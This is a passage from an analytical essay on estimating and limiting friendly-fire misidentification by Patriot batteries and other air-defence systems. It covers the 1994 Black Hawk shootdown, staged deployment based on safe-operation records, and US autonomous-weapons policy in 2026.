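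A narrower rule, requiring Patriot crews to get a higher command's approval before firing at anti-radiation missiles, would have affected only one of the 11 US engagements in that war, the one that destroyed the Tornado. But commanders could not have known this beforehand, and they had to consider that a real missile might kill a crew while it waited for an answer. The crew that shot down the Tornado could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

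The old software had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and the British inquiry preferred tighter criteria for that classification. To find out how many real missiles tighter criteria would miss, testers need a target that flies like one. DOT&E reported in 2016, thirteen years after the Tornado's loss, that the Army had postponed flight-testing its new software against such a target until 2021 because none was available.

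### Adding a second identification

Better IFF reduces the number of friendly aircraft that give no valid reply and so risk being mistaken for enemies. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) conclude that a valid encrypted reply would have stopped Patriot from classifying the Tornado as a threat. If Mode 5 halved the number of silent friendly flights in the imaginary war from 400 to 200, the expected errors would fall from four to two, provided that crews treated silent aircraft as before. They might not, because silence would be stronger evidence of an enemy. With ten enemy aircraft in the war, the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile would rise from 1 in 41 to 1 in 21.

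The share of silent aircraft is also fairly easy to measure. If 1% are silent, a sample of 10,000 flights should include about 100 silent ones, enough to estimate the share to within about 20% of its true value.

A visual check or a call to a higher command post works differently, since it comes after the software has labelled an aircraft hostile. Suppose such a check also stops crews from firing at 5% of real threats, either because the checker wrongly clears them or because the answer comes too late. The table applies this to the four expected errors in the imaginary war, assuming that each would destroy a friendly aircraft:

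| Real threats in the war | Wrong labels the check corrects | Friendly aircraft saved | Extra threats missed | Worthwhile if a missed threat costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 3.6 | 0.5 | 7.2 friendly aircraft |
| 10 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 friendly aircraft |
| 200 | 90% | 3.6 | 10 | 0.36 of a friendly aircraft |
| 200 | 25% | 1.0 | 10 | 0.1 of a friendly aircraft |

A check that is worthwhile in one war can be a serious mistake in another. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over Patriot's actions, but acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system. It also expected future wars to be more demanding than Iraq, with missiles and aircraft attacking at once. An evaluator could partly reconcile these aims by testing two modes, one with the check for quiet periods and one without it for mass attacks. But the crew would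 then lack the check when it was most likely to expect an enemy.

Testers have to measure how often a check stops justified shots and how often it stops mistaken ones. If crews held fire in none of 59 staged attacks, testers could be 95% confident that the check stops fewer than 5% of justified shots. Measuring how often it stops mistaken shots would require trials with wrong labels, in which the checker has the same information as in a war. A command centre that sees only what the battery reports may repeat the battery's mistake, as probably happened with the Navy jet in 2003.

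### Staying within tested conditions

A commander can also forbid the use of a system in conditions that no test covered. For example, a battery might have to stop firing at aircraft when its data link fails. If untested conditions make up 1% of demands, they could add as much as one percentage point to the error rate. If crews recognise those conditions 95% of the time and stop firing, the most they can add falls 20-fold to 1 in 2,000, which is still far above one in a million.

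The rule works only if the crew recognises when the conditions no longer apply. The Gettysburg's new watch reportedly didn't know that its IFF was faulty, so a rule about faulty IFF would not have helped. Testers can check this by switching off a link or an interrogator during an exercise and timing how long the crew takes to notice. The rule also leaves an isolated battery less able to defend itself, and an enemy may have jammed its link for that purpose.

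### What became of the board's recommendations

The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair IFF, share a common picture of the airspace, give operators more control and set up corridors. By 2016 the Army had made some progress on IFF and the common picture. A new version of Patriot's software was meant to improve Mode 5 and reduce false tracks, but at first its IFF worked worse than the previous version's. In one flight test, Patriot destroyed a cruise missile using data from a separate radar. The Link 16 data link worked in another test but failed to start properly in a third.

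Operators got less help than the board had hoped. The Army's plan to move firing decisions to a larger team ran into the training problems described earlier, and DOT&E still found the training inadequate. DOT&E didn't mention corridors in its 2016 report, perhaps because planners have to draw new ones for each war. The Army had carried out 15 of DOT&E's 23 earlier recommendations. The eight still open included testing Patriot in large exercises with allied aircraft, which would have been a good opportunity to measure how often friendly aircraft seemed silent.

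### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected Iraq's Kurds, and the helicopters were carrying officials from the same operation. The most useful public account is GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort*, a 1997 review of the Air Force's investigation by the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). It describes almost every kind of safeguard discussed above:

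| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before other aircraft enter | The helicopters were already inside, and the F-15 pilots didn't know |
| An AWACS radar plane identifies unknown aircraft | Its crew knew the helicopters were in the zone but did not warn the pilots, who twice reported unknown contacts |
| IFF | The pilots reported no consistent friendly reply |
| Pilots report unknown aircraft to a command officer on the AWACS | They didn't contact him; he knew of the intercept but did not step in |
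| Visual identification | Each pilot made one pass and looked for two to four seconds |
| The second pilot confirms the identification | He had not identified the helicopters and did not say so |

These safeguards were not independent. The search rule was meant to keep friendly aircraft out of the fighters' way, but it also gave the pilots a reason to think that any aircraft they found was not a friend. The daily flight schedule listed only "as required" for the helicopters' times. The lead pilot told GAO he had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. As with the corridors, a rule that keeps most friendly aircraft out of an area can increase the danger to those that are there anyway.

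The IFF failure is still unexplained. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the helicopters for using a code meant for flights outside the zone. GAO disagreed, citing a later Air Force analysis. With the settings the lead pilot described for some of his queries, the F-15s should have shown a reply whatever code the helicopters used. The AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the helicopters at the time. The lead pilot said that day that he had also briefly received a valid encrypted reply, but later dismissed it as an anomaly. Correcting the code was sensible, but nobody can show that it removed the cause of the failure.

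After the accident, the accident board tested the visual check by filming an F-15 approaching a Black Hawk from different heights and distances. It concluded that the pilots were unlikely to have seen the helicopters' markings on the passes they flew. The Air Force could have run a similar test before the accident. If pilots on such passes mistook a Black Hawk for an Iraqi helicopter one time in ten, a test of 30 passes would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one mistake.

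### When practice drifts from the written procedure

The rule about reporting unknown aircraft was meant to slow an attack so that commanders could investigate. About a week before the shootdown, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored the command officer's orders to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft. The operation's director of flying then reminded the F-15 unit that the officer's word was final. A legal adviser to the accident board told GAO that contacting the officer "may not have been common practice". Other Black Hawk pilots said they routinely used the wrong IFF code inside the zone, and nobody had told them to stop.

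In his book *Friendly Fire*, Snook calls this "practical drift". People gradually move away from a written procedure as they adapt it to their daily work, and each group may assume that the others still follow it. Leveson, Allen and Storey trace the shootdown to inadequate control at every level of the organisation. An Air Force task force concluded more narrowly that two crews had performed badly and that the accident did not point to a larger problem in the service. The other pilots' habits are good evidence that the problem went beyond those two crews, at least within this operation.

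An evaluator therefore has to test the procedure as people actually carry it out. This can take little work. If pilots skipped the call to the command officer in one intercept out of five, a check of 20 randomly chosen recordings would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one skipped call. Evaluators would have to repeat the check regularly, since compliance in the operation's first month is weak evidence of compliance in its third year.

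A clean safety record can't replace such checks. The operation had flown more than 50,000 hours in over 1,000 days without a major accident. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of about one accident in 17,000 flight hours. But the safeguards against friendly fire matter mainly when fighters intercept an unknown aircraft that turns out to be friendly. If 20 such intercepts had all ended safely, the upper bound would be 14% per intercept. In *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Eflein quotes the Air Force Secretary as stating in 1993 that such missions had needed no special training programmes.

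Within a day of the shootdown, commanders began to change the procedures. They tightened the rules for attacking Iraqi helicopters, put Black Hawk flight times on the daily schedule and required aircraft to confirm a working encrypted IFF before entering the zone. They also gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters and painted white stripes on their rotor blades. These changes affect several terms of the formula, so they may well have reduced the risk a lot, but nobody published a measurement of how much. A team made more than 40 recommendations in 1994, and a review team made 166 more in October 1995.

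GAO found it difficult to say whether a direct call to the command officer under the reporting rule would have changed the outcome. He already knew about the intercept and had not expected the pilots to fire so quickly.

### Earning more exposure in stages

If an evaluator can't justify using a system everywhere at once, commanders might start with a small deployment and expand it as the system's clean record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how much further use such a record can support. Their calculation, developed for self-driving vehicles, uses conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier.

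In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability P that the system has no fault that could cause the accident in question. After T demands without an accident, the worst-case probability of getting through another kT demands is the smallest value of

[P + (1 − P)x¹⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P)x]

for any x between 0 and 1. Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T demands. A very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a nearly perfect one will probably survive the next stage too, so the worst case lies in between.

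The first two columns below come from Bishop and colleagues' results for 95% confidence. The third applies them to a battery that starts with 1,000 friendly flights without an error and expands as fast as the method allows:

| Starting confidence that there is no fault | Further use supported, as a multiple of the record | Stages to reach 41,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 3 |
| 82% | 1 | 6 |
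| 72% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 21 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 95 |

For an assessor with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini calculated an even chance that a clean period would be followed by another of the same length. Starting 82% confident that there is no fault raises that chance to 95%. The method is less demanding than bounding the error rate, because it covers only the next stage instead of all future use.

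The first 1,000 flights have no earlier record to support them. An assessor who starts out 82% confident that the system has no fault has to accept up to an 18% chance of an error during those flights. The first stage should therefore take place where an error can't kill anyone, for example with crews classifying real air traffic while their launchers are disconnected. The total risk over all the stages is also at most 18%, however many there are, because a system without a fault never makes the error.

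The hardest part is justifying the starting confidence. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial chance of having no dangerous fault is plausible for very simple systems, but generally not for complex ones that rely on machine learning. They point out that even expensively checked software has had gross faults. For example, the control system of the first Ariane 5 rocket was certain to destroy it. Patriot's record in 2003 rules out assuming that that version of the whole system had no dangerous fault. A better candidate might be a simple interlock that blocks any launch against an aircraft that has just given a valid IFF reply.

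For more complex systems, the assessor can instead state a probability that the error rate is below some very low limit. This works only while the next stage is short enough that a system at that limit would almost certainly complete it without an accident. In the simplest version, a single accident removes all confidence, which Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable early in a system's use. The method becomes unsuitable later, because even an acceptably safe system will eventually have an accident.

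The pace of use matters too. With a constant number of vehicles and k equal to 5, one clean year supports another five. If the fleet grows steadily from nothing, one year supports only about another year and a half, because more vehicles use up the allowance faster. A war can use it up much faster still. Suppose a battery observes 100 friendly flights a day for a year without an error, and the assessor started at 82%. The record supports another 36,500 flights, which would take a year in peacetime but only 27 days at the average pace of the 2003 war.

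### Why a new theatre or new software resets the record

That calculation assumes that the wartime flights resemble the peacetime ones. Suppose the share of flights with silent transponders rises from 1% to 10%. In the worst case, the only fault affects silent aircraft. The record then contains 365 relevant flights and supports another 365. In the war, those would arrive within 3,650 flights, or less than three days. If the war adds a condition that never occurred in peacetime, the record gives no support for flights under that condition.

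Patriot went through such a change in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that the system's operating methods, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for conditions in Iraq. Even a perfect record against heavy attacks would have provided little evidence about how the system would perform in a war with few missiles and many friendly flights.

A software update can also reduce the confidence gained from past use. Suppose years of clean use have made an assessor 99% confident that the current version has no dangerous fault, and the assessor is 90% confident that an update adds no new fault. If these judgements are independent, confidence in the new version is 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%. The old record can't raise this figure, because nobody had used the updated code. The staged deployment has to start again, though with more confidence than the original 82%.

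Bishop and colleagues describe an exception for changes that engineers can show don't reduce safety. The old record then remains valid and, if anything, understates the new version's safety. But engineers need evidence that safety hasn't declined. Patriot's IFF, for example, got worse after its software update. One inexpensive check is to run all the logged tracks through the new version and examine every label that changed. This can reveal new mistakes in situations the log covers, but not in others.

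### Rules for AI-enabled and autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, including those that lead to unintended attacks. It updates a 2012 directive that, as the Federation of American Scientists explained at the time, defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action.

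According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the armed forces must, among other things, test the hardware and software, train operators to understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, and provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand. The Patriot record shows why these requirements matter, but none of them sets a maximum rate of misidentification. "Minimise" doesn't set a limit either, since developers could do everything practical and still produce a system that mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for an enemy. By contrast, the engineers at Sizewell B had to demonstrate a stated failure rate, which determined how many tests they needed.

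Outsiders can't easily tell whether reviewers ask for such a number. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

The policy is also changing. According to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. CSIS also discusses treating the whole chain of steps leading to an attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. This would suit assessments of misidentification, because the error rate depends on the whole chain.

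A press release from Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect US and allied forces if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. Shortened testing is a particular concern for adapted commercial models, because a good record in civilian use is weak evidence of how well a model distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

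Congress has been considering its own rules for AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported in July in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to move faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for weapons that destroy drones. In December, Vincent (2026) reported on plans for a new autonomous warfare command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

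Regulators can approve a system faster without accepting weaker evidence if the first deployments are small, crews keep complete logs, and each expansion depends on a clean record. A counter-drone system could spend its first months classifying the drones and aircraft around a base without being able to fire. If commanders instead send it straight to a war in large numbers, they will learn its error rate while it is able to shoot down the aircraft it misidentifies.
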